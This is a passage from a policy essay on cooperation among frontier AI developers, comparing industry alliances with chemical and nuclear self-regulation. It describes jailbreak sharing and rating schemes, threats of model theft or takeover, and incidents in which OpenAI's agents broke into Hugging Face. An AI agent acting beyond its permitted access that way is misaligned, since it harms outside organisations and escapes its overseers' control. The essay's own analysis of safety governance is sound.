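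OpenAI could easily make the clause more believable. It could name two outside organisations to judge whether a project qualifies, publish the tests they would use, and say whether "assisting" means advice, staff or computing power. It could also rehearse giving this help. For example, a developer with 100,000 chips could lend 1,000 of them to a rival's safety team for three months to see whether the two companies' engineers can work together. Both companies would need legal advice first, but the trial would use only 1% of the lender's computing power and would show them which legal, access and security requirements get in the way.

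### A CERN for AI

Governments could also set up a joint project, which proponents often call a "CERN for AI". Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, because none of them could easily afford the best equipment alone. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results.

The name covers very different ideas. Some people want a public laboratory that does safety research alongside the companies. In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared CERN to a European plan for data centres shared by scientists and companies. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis went much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), proposing one secure international institution that would develop advanced AI while its member countries banned such work everywhere else. GoodAI's United AI had a similar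 ambition, though it began with companies. Scher and colleagues also want governments to restrict the most powerful AI, but they would postpone building it rather than build it together. No multinational project to build AGI existed in early December 2026.

CERN is an encouraging precedent for the public laboratory but a poor one for joint AGI development. Its discoveries have little immediate commercial or military value, so its members lose almost nothing by sharing them. An AGI project would have to keep its weights secret, and a country that left could take valuable knowledge with it. CERN also didn't have to compete with private companies that were already building better particle accelerators. Anthropic's stock market listing alone raised many times CERN's annual budget, so governments would find it hard to outspend AI companies and would probably have to buy or compel their cooperation.

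Intelsat, an international consortium that began building a global satellite network in 1964, had to deal with commercial interests and unequal members. Countries held shares, and the American share started at about 61% and shrank as others joined and used the network more. This gave the strongest member a reason to join and the weaker ones a reason to stay. But the United States could largely set the terms because it was far ahead in satellites, and no AI developer has that kind of lead now.

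The most serious objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that merging the West's AGI projects would be a bad idea, largely for this reason. Whoever controlled the project could control the most powerful technology in the world, with no competitor able to match it. Supporters of a single project could reply that a race might leave one company in the same position, with fewer people monitoring it.

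Careful rules would reduce the danger without removing it. Suppose the project had five members and required four of them to approve every large training run and every release. The weights could be encrypted so that using the model required keys from four members, which would prevent any single member from seizing it. But four members could still combine against the fifth, or all five against everyone else. Outsiders would need their own protection, such as a right to inspect the project and a legal guarantee of access to its products.

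Losing competition is a more ordinary problem, but it could make AI less safe as well as more expensive. Customers of a sole developer couldn't switch to another if its models were carelessly built, and no rival would test them independently, so flaws its team missed would affect everyone. A joint project might also have little effect on the race if the most determined competitors stayed out of it.

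These objections are strong enough that companies shouldn't treat a single AGI project as the natural goal of cooperation. A joint body could instead develop security measures, test environments and methods for monitoring agents, license them to anyone on equal terms, and sell no AI models of its own. Each member would keep training its own models and competing for customers. A government, rather than the companies that stood to gain a monopoly, could later decide whether the danger justified a single project. If it chose one, the joint body's engineers would at least have worked together before.

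### Amodei's three steps and the employees' letter

The senior employees' letter of July 2026, which the subscribers cited in their lawsuit, was about slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. This makes gradual cooperation especially difficult. If each generation of models helps build the next one faster, rivals could face the highest stakes before they have finished their second or third joint project.

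The letter committed no company to anything, but it is some evidence about the people who would have to carry out an agreement. A rival whose senior researchers have publicly asked for a slowdown will find it harder to secretly break an agreement to slow down, because some of them might object or tell outsiders. But employees take a risk when they talk to outsiders, as OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows.

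Amodei followed on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed three steps: assessors embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic promised to take the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk posted that Amodei was right.

| Step | What had happened by early December 2026 | What was still missing |
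|---|---|---|
| Embedded assessors | METR was working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had agreements with four organisations | Checks on whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, and assessors that companies can't dismiss |
| Industry coordination on pace | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were discussing safety measures, and OpenAI and Anthropic had each delayed some training on their own | Any public agreement on pace, and legal permission to make one |
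| International cooperation | The United States and China had agreed to a channel for AI incidents and further talks | Any limit on development, and a way to check it |

The third row relies on *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). A channel for reporting incidents doesn't slow anyone's AI development, and it is a sensible small start between two governments that distrust each other, much like sharing threat reports between companies.

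So companies have begun the first step but have done little more than discuss the second and third. The order makes sense, because rivals can't rely on an agreed pace until somebody can check it. Each company could also take the first step alone, at modest cost and without any promise from a competitor. Their having begun it is therefore weak evidence that they will take the second, in which a company that slows down could lose hundreds of millions of dollars to one that doesn't.

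A smaller step could come between the first two. Anthropic and OpenAI could each separately publish which safety results would make it halt a training run, and let its embedded assessor report whether it followed that rule. Neither company would depend on the other's promise, and after a few large training runs each would know how its rival behaves when keeping a promise is expensive.

AGI developers may not have much time to move from small exchanges to joint development. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in only four years, AI models went from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Partners that took on one slightly larger project each year would have completed four projects in that time.

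### When to move up and when to stop

Before agreeing to a larger project, a company should look for an occasion when its rival could have gained by cheating and didn't. For example, the rival may have reported an embarrassing incident a week before a product launch, or delayed a release because of a test it had promised to run. One such occasion is better evidence that the rival can be trusted than many friendly meetings. If there hasn't been one, the company should redesign the next project so that the rival has to give something up to keep its promise.

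Before a company starts a new project with a rival, an outsider should also have confirmed that the rival did what it promised. The new project should use mostly the same people, since trust between two teams may not survive a change of staff. It should also resemble the larger project the partners hope to reach. A company that hopes for a joint pause will learn more from a one-week pause in some minor training than from another exchange of test methods. Even a one-week pause needs a lawyer's approval if the companies agree on it.

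A company's maximum possible loss should at most double from one project to the next. This is a rough rule based on Andreoni and Samuelson's best results, and nobody has tested it on companies. In the earlier examples, a company risked $1 million in an exchange of test methods and $300 million in a three-month pause. Getting from $1 million to $300 million by doubling takes nine increases, which is more than two years at three months per project.

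A company that expects AGI sooner can't go straight to joint development, because cooperation is most likely to fail when exchanges grow by a large step. It can instead divide the large project into smaller pieces or improve the checks. Monthly reports, for example, would cut the possible loss in the pause to $100 million, which would remove two doublings from the series of exchanges and save six months.

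Some signs should make a company stop, whatever the schedule allows:

- The rival wants a much larger project soon after an easy success, and wants fewer checks on it.
- Its assessor loses access, or answers "unable to tell" twice in a row about the same promise.
- It sends junior staff and old methods while asking for the company's best. SEMATECH's members were similarly reluctant to share what they were good at.
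- It cuts its own safety team because the joint project now does the work.
- Its leaders start to say that the next model will decide the race.
- One partner gains enough control over the joint staff, data or computing power that the others could no longer leave and carry on alone.

Two developers can stop raising the stakes without ending the relationship. If the rival made an honest mistake, they can return to a smaller project that they are almost certain to complete. They shouldn't just retry the failed one, because in Ye and colleagues' experiment, groups that failed in one period succeeded less than 20% of the time in the next, when the stake stayed the same or rose. The researchers never tested a lower stake after a failure, so returning to a smaller project is a reasonable guess rather than a proven remedy.

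If the rival cheated deliberately, the company should stop sharing anything it couldn't safely publish. It should still warn the rival about dangerous flaws, because the rival's customers did nothing wrong.

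## Learning from self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear industries

When two developers cooperate, each can walk away from a partner that cheats. An industry-wide alliance is harder to keep honest, because a careless member keeps benefiting from the group's good name unless the others expel it. The American chemical and nuclear industries have decades of experience with this problem. After a disaster turned the public against it, each industry set up a scheme to make and enforce rules for its members. The chemical industry's scheme had almost no penalties, while the nuclear industry's had several.

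### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak hurt the reputation of every chemical company because most people couldn't tell one from another. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). In 1989 the main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched a programme called Responsible Care and required its members to join.

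The programme's six codes listed over 100 management practices, but none set a limit on pollution. Members had to achieve "ongoing reduction" of waste, and King and Lenox noted that using less paper in the office could count. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. Nash explains in *Industry Codes of Practice* that members at first had no deadline, and that only a consultant saw their individual results. From 1996 the association gave the names of laggards to a committee of its board, which urged those companies to do more. Some reportedly resigned, but the association says it expelled nobody.

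Outsiders had trouble checking even simple promises. Members were supposed to make their safety and environmental policies public, so in 1992 campaigners called 192 of their plants and asked nine questions about those policies. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*).

### Members against non-members

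King and Lenox tested the programme using a federal database to which American factories above a certain size must report their toxic emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, since a pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They based the weights on the smallest spill that a company must report as an emergency, which is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit that year. A plant's score was the difference between its actual and expected emissions.

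Companies with worse scores were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known companies, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. The evidence that membership hurt companies' performance is therefore weak, but there was no sign that it helped.

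The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the decade, but the faster decline after 1990 came mostly from companies outside the programme. After adjustment for size and other differences, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members.

A company that expects trouble in cutting its pollution might join to get help, in which case the programme would not have caused its slow progress. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, but wouldn't directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. In a sample of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that membership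 raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the estimated increase was equivalent to losing more than three years of progress.

The exact figure is uncertain. In an earlier working paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger measured air pollution relative to a plant's workforce and found increases of 7–9%, but only in some versions of the analysis. Their method also assumes that what a company learns at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another. None of their estimates suggests that the average member polluted less because of the programme.

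### Why companies with poor records joined

Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, compares membership to insurance. After an accident, a member can point to the industry's code as evidence that it wasn't negligent. This protection is most valuable to the companies most likely to need it, and it gives them less reason to clean up.

Suppose a company with a poor record has a 5% chance each year of a scandal that would cost it $100 million. It could cut the chance to 1% by spending $3 million a year on cleaner equipment. Membership costs $1 million a year in fees and paperwork and halves the cost of any scandal.

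| Choice | Yearly spending ($m) | Expected scandal losses ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out, change nothing | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Stay out, clean up | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Join, change nothing | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Join, clean up | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The company would clean up if the programme didn't exist, but with the programme available, its cheapest choice is to join and change nothing. A company that was already clean would pay $1 million to save half a million, so it would stay out unless it cared about the whole industry's reputation. Expelling members that don't clean up would remove the option of joining and changing nothing.

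The programme has a better record on accidents than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants between 1988 and 2001, a reduction of 69%. Their second method, which compared members with similar non-members, gave an estimate less than a quarter as large. The difference between accidents and pollution makes sense, because much of the harm from pollution falls on other people, while an explosion injures a company's own workers and wrecks its own plant. Members therefore had good reason to follow advice on preventing explosions. The benefit may not have lasted, because Li and colleagues found no significant effect of membership on accidents from 1995 to 2010.

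### What outside certification changed

The association overhauled the programme in 2002. Responding to the research that year, it told the Duke Chronicle that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added mandatory security rules with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member also had to hire accredited auditors to certify its management system every three years.

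Certification seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018), a similar study of 1,136 plants, found no significant effect on accidents.

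In a 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues reported two facts that may explain this. First, the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but did not require it to reach any particular level of emissions. Second, government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, which made most of what members had promised compulsory for everyone.

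King was more hopeful in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business). He wrote that the reforms seemed to have helped, because members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But he relied on an article published in 2005, the year certification became compulsory, so it came too early to show what certification achieved.

### The nuclear industry's institute

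In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's other reactors realised that another accident at any plant might close them all. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every operator joined.

About every two years, INPO sends a team of around twenty people to each plant for roughly two weeks. Some are on loan from other operators, so they know what a well-run control room looks like. The team watches the staff at work, examines maintenance and training, and compares what it sees with INPO's detailed standards. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

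INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but it shows them to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, company by company. An executive with a bad rating has to face colleagues whose own plants depend on nobody having an accident. The operators insure their plants through a company they own jointly, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. The insurer also requires INPO membership, so an operator can't easily resign to avoid criticism.

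INPO's oversight is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut a reactor down. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a member, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. They quote Joseph Rees, who wrote a book on INPO, calling the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

INPO has needed that help. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a damning assessment, and the company's top executives soon left.

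### How much credit INPO deserves

American power reactors became much more reliable after the Three Mile Island meltdown in 1979, and none has melted down since. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and less than one a year by the late 1990s. Plants produced under 60% of their maximum possible output around 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s.

INPO probably contributed, but nobody can say how much. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, operators gained experience, owners had a strong financial reason to prevent shutdowns, and some of the worst plants closed. Every operator joined INPO at about the same time, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger noted this problem for self-regulation in concentrated industries generally.

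INPO's inspections can also miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had developed over years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it.

### Five tests for a working alliance

| | Responsible Care | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Duties | Management practices without pollution limits | Detailed operating standards |
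| Checking | By members themselves, then by auditors of management systems from 2005 | By visiting teams, with the NRC inspecting separately |
| Consequences | Private pressure and no expulsions in the first decade | Bad ratings in front of peers, dearer insurance and referral to the NRC |
| Resources | Mostly members' own staff in the early years | About $1 million per reactor a year around 2010 |
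| Changed conduct | No sign of it on pollution, some on accidents | Large improvements with several possible causes |

The comparison suggests five questions to ask about any industry alliance. King's article most directly supports the second and third because it names penalties and impartial checks as conditions for success.

1. Specific duties: could a member break the rules? A reader can check this by trying to describe a violation. "Take safety seriously" fails, while "run these four tests and publish the results 14 days before release" passes.
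2. Outside checking: does somebody whom the member can't dismiss examine what it actually does? The assessor's contract should show who can end the work, and its reports should sometimes contradict a member. An outsider can also repeat the campaigners' experiment by sending every member the same nine questions and counting the answers.
3. Consequences for failure: what happened to the last member that broke a rule? Competition law makes fines between rivals risky, so the evidence will usually be a suspension, a published finding or a referral to a regulator. If a large alliance has never penalised anyone in ten years, it probably never will.
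4. Resources in proportion to the task: could the staff do the work the alliance claims to do? Suppose five developers each release four major models a year, and a proper check takes five people six weeks. The alliance needs 600 person-weeks a year, or about 13 full-time assessors. If its accounts show a staff of four, most of the checking isn't happening.
5. Changed conduct: did members do anything they wouldn't have done anyway? The best evidence is a comparison with non-members, before and after joining. Where there are no suitable non-members, each company could deposit its safety plans and budget with an outsider before it joins, and the outsider could later report what changed. Anything the law already requires doesn't count.

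The fifth test matters most, because an alliance that fails it is superficial however impressive its procedures are. It also takes the longest to apply, so in an alliance's first year or two a company will have to rely mainly on the other four. Certified Responsible Care shows why that is risky. It had accredited auditors and regular audits, but as far as anyone could measure, certification did not lower its members' emissions.

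### How far the lessons apply to AI

King and Lenox could find a small difference between members and non-members because they studied about 1,500 companies. With only four or five frontier developers, one unusual company can change the average, and there may be no comparable developer outside the alliance. Anyone judging an AI alliance will therefore have to look at individual decisions, such as whether a company delayed a particular release because of a rule.

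The small number of companies also helps, because a few chief executives can shame one another more effectively than 160 can. But INPO could turn to the NRC when shame failed. American AI developers have no federal regulator with comparable powers, which is a problem for any industry-run body, including the planned AI standards authority.

AI also changes much faster than chemical plants or reactors. Responsible Care's members had until the end of 1999 to adopt all the practices launched in 1989. INPO can visit every two years because the reactor usually won't have been replaced, but an AI developer might train, release and retire a model in that time. An AI alliance should therefore inspect a company when it begins a large training run or gives its agents new powers.

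Harm is harder to measure in AI than in the chemical and nuclear industries. Chemical companies had to report their emissions by law, and a reactor's emergency shutdown is hard to overlook. AI developers have no agreed unit of harm, and each largely decides for itself what counts as an incident. A company that improves its monitoring may report more incidents even as it becomes safer. King and Lenox similarly worried that members of the chemical industry's program might look dirtier simply because they reported emissions more carefully. An AI alliance needs a common definition of an incident before anyone can use its members' figures to judge it.

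The biggest difference between the nuclear industry and AI is competition. For INPO's first two decades, most operators were local monopolies, and state regulators let them recover reasonable safety costs from customers. A utility in Ohio lost nothing by telling one in Georgia how to prevent an accident. Many reactors have sold electricity in competitive markets since the late 1990s, and the economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that their safety had generally not got worse. That is encouraging, but these reactors earn the most by running without interruption, which requires careful maintenance, while an AI developer can sometimes earn more by releasing a model before the tests are finished.

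## Judging AI industry alliances by what they produce

Two AI alliances, the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum, are old enough to have a record. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a third body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Here is how each does on the five tests from the chemical and nuclear industries.

| Test | Partnership on AI (2016) | Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Standards Authority (planned) |
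|---|---|---|---|
| Specific duties | Broad principles that are hard to break | Limits on how members use shared information, but apparently no duty to share any | Standards for tests and incident reports, still unwritten |
| Outside checking | None of members' conduct | None in public | Would certify auditors, and might test models itself |
| Consequences for failure | No known penalties | No known penalties | Undecided |
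| Resources for the task | Enough for research and guidance | Enough for research and guidance, too little for inspections | Unknown, probably from industry |
| Changed conduct | Little sign of it | The Forum reports improvements but names none | Too early to tell |

### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016, and Apple joined a few months later. The companies provided the early funding, and foundations have since contributed too. Non-profits and universities soon outnumbered companies among the members, and people from outside the industry held half the board seats.

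Members endorsed a list of principles. One was to try to make AI "benefit and empower as many people as possible", and it is hard to say what would violate it. Another opposed uses of AI that would violate human rights. A company could break that one, but nobody was responsible for deciding whether it had.

The Partnership has produced some useful work. In a 2019 report, it warned American courts against detaining people on the basis of risk-prediction software without an individual hearing. In 2020 it launched a public database of harm involving AI systems, which a separate organisation now runs. It published guidance on AI-generated video and audio in 2023, with OpenAI, TikTok and the BBC among the first supporters. But the 2019 report's recommendations applied much more to courts and the makers of their software than to the big technology companies in the Partnership.

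Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It had found no sign that the Partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically, and it thought groups like itself had a shrinking role. It had also come to favour a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, which an alliance that included sellers of the technology was unlikely to support.

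In the Partnership's defence, it was set up to study problems and recommend good practice, and one disappointed member can't see everything that happens inside a hundred organisations. But Access Now had taken part as a member, and its complaint was about what matters most here.

Facial recognition is a fair test of the complaint, because three founding members changed their policies on it in June 2020. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a national law governed it. They acted within days of one another, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd and after years of pressure from civil-rights groups and researchers. The protests and pressure explain the timing much better than membership of an alliance that was nearly four years old.

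The 2023 guidance is the best place to look for a changed practice, because its supporters agreed to write case studies about using it. The case studies show, for example, what a company did about labelling AI-generated images. But the companies wrote their own case studies, and several were already working on labels, so it is hard to tell what the guidance added.

### What the Frontier Model Forum has published

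Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not members. The Forum gives itself three mandates, none of which involves requiring members to do anything: to identify best practices, advance research, and help companies, governments and others share information.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports published by the end of July 2026. All five reports are about safety frameworks, the policies in which a developer sets out which dangers would make it add safeguards or stop. About a third of the briefs concern biological risks. A start-up can read all of this for free and save months of work. But the list can't show whether the Forum's six members follow the advice. The Forum could fix that by publishing a table of which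 members had adopted each of its main recommendations, and when.

The Forum also pays for research. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), its director's statement to a House subcommittee in June, puts the money allocated to security research and evaluations at more than $10 million. The Forum's AI Safety Fund made its first grants in April 2024 and announced another group of recipients in December 2025. Philanthropists helped to start the fund, so not all of this money came from the Forum's members.

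The Forum's $10 million over nearly three years is about $3.5 million a year. Anthropic alone expects to spend at least $200 million a year on embedded evaluation, so the Forum's research money is less than 2% of what one member plans to spend on one kind of safety work. The comparison is a little unfair because members also lend the Forum their experts' time, but it gives a sense of where the companies spend when they want something done. The sum is reasonable for grants and reports, but it would pay for little inspection if the Forum had to do any.

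### The part only members can see

The Forum's most important project is private. In March 2025, twenty months after the Forum began, its members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange three kinds of information about frontier AI:

- Weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, or training data that an attacker has tampered with.
- Threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal a model or gain control of it.
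- Dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human direction.

The Frontier Model Forum's terms for sharing information are sensible. Its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine purposes for which a member may use what it receives, all related to safety or security. For example, a company can use a rival's report to test its own model or block an attack. Using the report to improve a product in some other way would break the rules, but withholding information apparently wouldn't, because the agreement allows members to share but doesn't seem to require it.

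In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum announced that members had shared all three kinds of information. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It also reports that, as a by-product, the Forum had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either a legitimate researcher or somebody planning an attack. The May brief went further and credited the sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

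| Question | What is public | What only members can know |
|---|---|---|
| Have members shared anything? | Yes, in all three categories | How many reports, and from which members |
| Has anyone fixed a flaw because of it? | The Forum reports improvements | Which flaw, in which model, and how quickly |
| Would members have learned of it anyway? | Nothing | Whether the same warning had already reached them another way |
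| Has a member withheld something important? | Nothing | Possibly not even the other members know |

Neither document gives a single number or describes a flaw that one member reported and another repaired. Some of this secrecy is justified. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream*, experts review everything the Forum publishes about cyber risks because the details could help attackers. But the Forum could publish counts without helping attackers. It could disclose, for example, that members had sent 40 reports in a year, that 25 described a flaw in another member's model, and that the owner had fixed 18 of those within two weeks. Those figures would show that the channel worked. The Forum could also describe one old jailbreak each year after every member had blocked it. Software companies have made similar disclosures for decades, giving security flaws public numbers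 and crediting whoever found them.

The months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face are the best public test of the agreement, which covers models acting on their own. In May 2026, when the first warning signs appeared at OpenAI, the Forum recommended voluntary sharing as the channel for near-misses and early warnings. There is no public evidence that OpenAI used that channel. OpenAI missed several of the signs, so it probably had nothing ready to send.

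A report to the Forum might have helped Anthropic and Meta, whose own incidents ITPro traced to the same testing contractor. It wouldn't have reached Hugging Face, which was not a member. The Forum plans to extend the sharing to non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, so the next company in Hugging Face's position would still find out late.

The Forum also argues that taking part in a sharing scheme shouldn't trigger a legal duty to report to a regulator, because that duty would make companies share less. It probably would, but without it, near-misses would stay among the companies that had them. One compromise would let developers speak freely for 30 days and then require a short public notice of anything that could have harmed an outsider.

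### A scale for jailbreaks

The Frontier Model Forum's newest product is easier to judge because anyone can read it. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a shared way to rate jailbreaks that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. An assessor scores how much ability the jailbreak adds, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover.

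For example, one jailbreak might get a model to explain an attack already in textbooks, using a sentence anyone could paste in. Another might get a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in a bank's network, but only after a specialist had spent a week on it. The second is far more dangerous, though harder to use. Without a common scale, two companies could reasonably disagree about which to fix first, and a company embarrassed by headlines about the textbook attack might put its engineers on that jailbreak.

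The framework is at version 1.0, and the Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. It also plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. This is the right test, because a scale is no use if OpenAI rates a jailbreak as severe and Google rates the same one as minor. Five of the six members supplied statements of support for the launch. Meta was the exception, though that may not mean anything.

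The Forum's announcement sets no deadline for repairing a serious jailbreak and no rating at which a member must withdraw its model. The common scale is a useful measurement, but a deadline would add a duty that a member could break. Each company could set its own deadline by promising its customers that it will fix anything in the top tier within, say, 72 hours. Outsiders could then use the scale to compare the promises, and separate promises would raise much less concern under competition law than a deadline the six companies agreed on together.

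### A brokers' regulator without the government

The plan for the Standards Authority grew out of Demis Hassabis's July 2026 proposal for an American body to test the most powerful models before release. He thought it would need a lot of money, probably mostly from industry, to hire good people and pay for computing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

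Nine days later, the plan had a tentative name and no longer included a government role. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that they had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House executive order didn't get enough support inside the administration. The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

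Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, a Bengali account of the same report, adds that the authority would turn the companies' existing safety promises into specific, testable criteria. That would be real progress on the first of the five tests. The companies had not decided whether the authority would test models itself or only write standards. They had approached two possible chief executives: Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office.

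None of the three companies seems to have announced a launch by early December. On 30 November OpenAI was still calling on developers to work together on common safety standards, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. An announcement from one of the authority's founders would be better evidence of a formal launch than press coverage, much of which repeats The Information's story.

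Reuters reported that the companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore choose theirs before the authority exists to certify any. If the authority later rejected an auditor that one of its founders was already paying, that would be an early sign of independence.

The model for the authority is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them. It works because federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong, so an expelled firm loses most of its business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions.

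Without a law like that, a developer could leave the Standards Authority and release its model the next day. The founders haven't publicly settled what powers the authority would have. If they gave it the power to punish, using that power could break competition law, because the authority would be a private group punishing competitors. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for making its members cut off a Texas dealer's direct telephone lines without telling him why. Congress had allowed the exchange to police itself, but the SEC had no power to review that decision, and the dealer had no chance to defend himself. The Standards Authority would have even less legal protection than the exchange, because Congress has given it no role.

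The authority could still put pressure on developers by publishing every result, including "refused to take part", and letting customers react. A hospital or government department could buy only certified models, and an insurer could charge more to cover the others, as the nuclear operators' insurer does for badly rated plants. Customers and insurers, rather than competitors, would then penalize a developer that lost certification.

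The authority would also need to work fast. David Robinson, who recently left a senior post on OpenAI's safety team, said "the time between model generations is measured in weeks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). Suppose each of the three founders released a model every month, and a proper check took five people six weeks. The authority would need about 23 full-time assessors for its founders' models alone. It could afford them if Hassabis gets the funding he wants. Timing would be a harder problem, because each check would take longer than the gap between releases. The authority would have to start work while a model was still in training, so its founders would have to give it access much earlier than most outside testers have had.

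Robinson said that letting the laboratories police themselves is "no substitute for hard law". History supports him in the case of FINRA, since most of FINRA's power comes from the law.

### Whom the standards might keep out

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the leading companies deciding who writes them. Cohere competes with the three founders, so he has a commercial reason to object, but the problem he describes is real.

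Suppose certifying a model costs $2 million. A developer with $40 billion in revenue would hardly notice, while a start-up with $20 million would spend a tenth of its revenue on one certificate. If large customers insisted on certification, the start-up might lose them even though no one had shown that its model was unsafe.

Open-weight developers could have a worse problem, because once people have downloaded a model, its maker can't monitor what they do with it or take it back after an accident. A standard that required either of those things would exclude every open model, however harmless. Excluding a model that could help somebody attack a power grid might be right. Meserole points out that when developers openly release a model distilled from a stronger one, criminals can get many of the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. Excluding a model that mostly summarises documents,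 though, would just remove a competitor.

The authority can avoid most of this by basing its requirements on what a model can do. A cheap first test, costing perhaps $10,000, could exempt weaker models from the rest of the process, and fees could rise with revenue. Gomez's question about who writes the rules would remain. The obvious answer is to give some of the votes to people who don't work for the founders, and whether the founders do this will be good evidence of their motives.

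### Is it all publicity?

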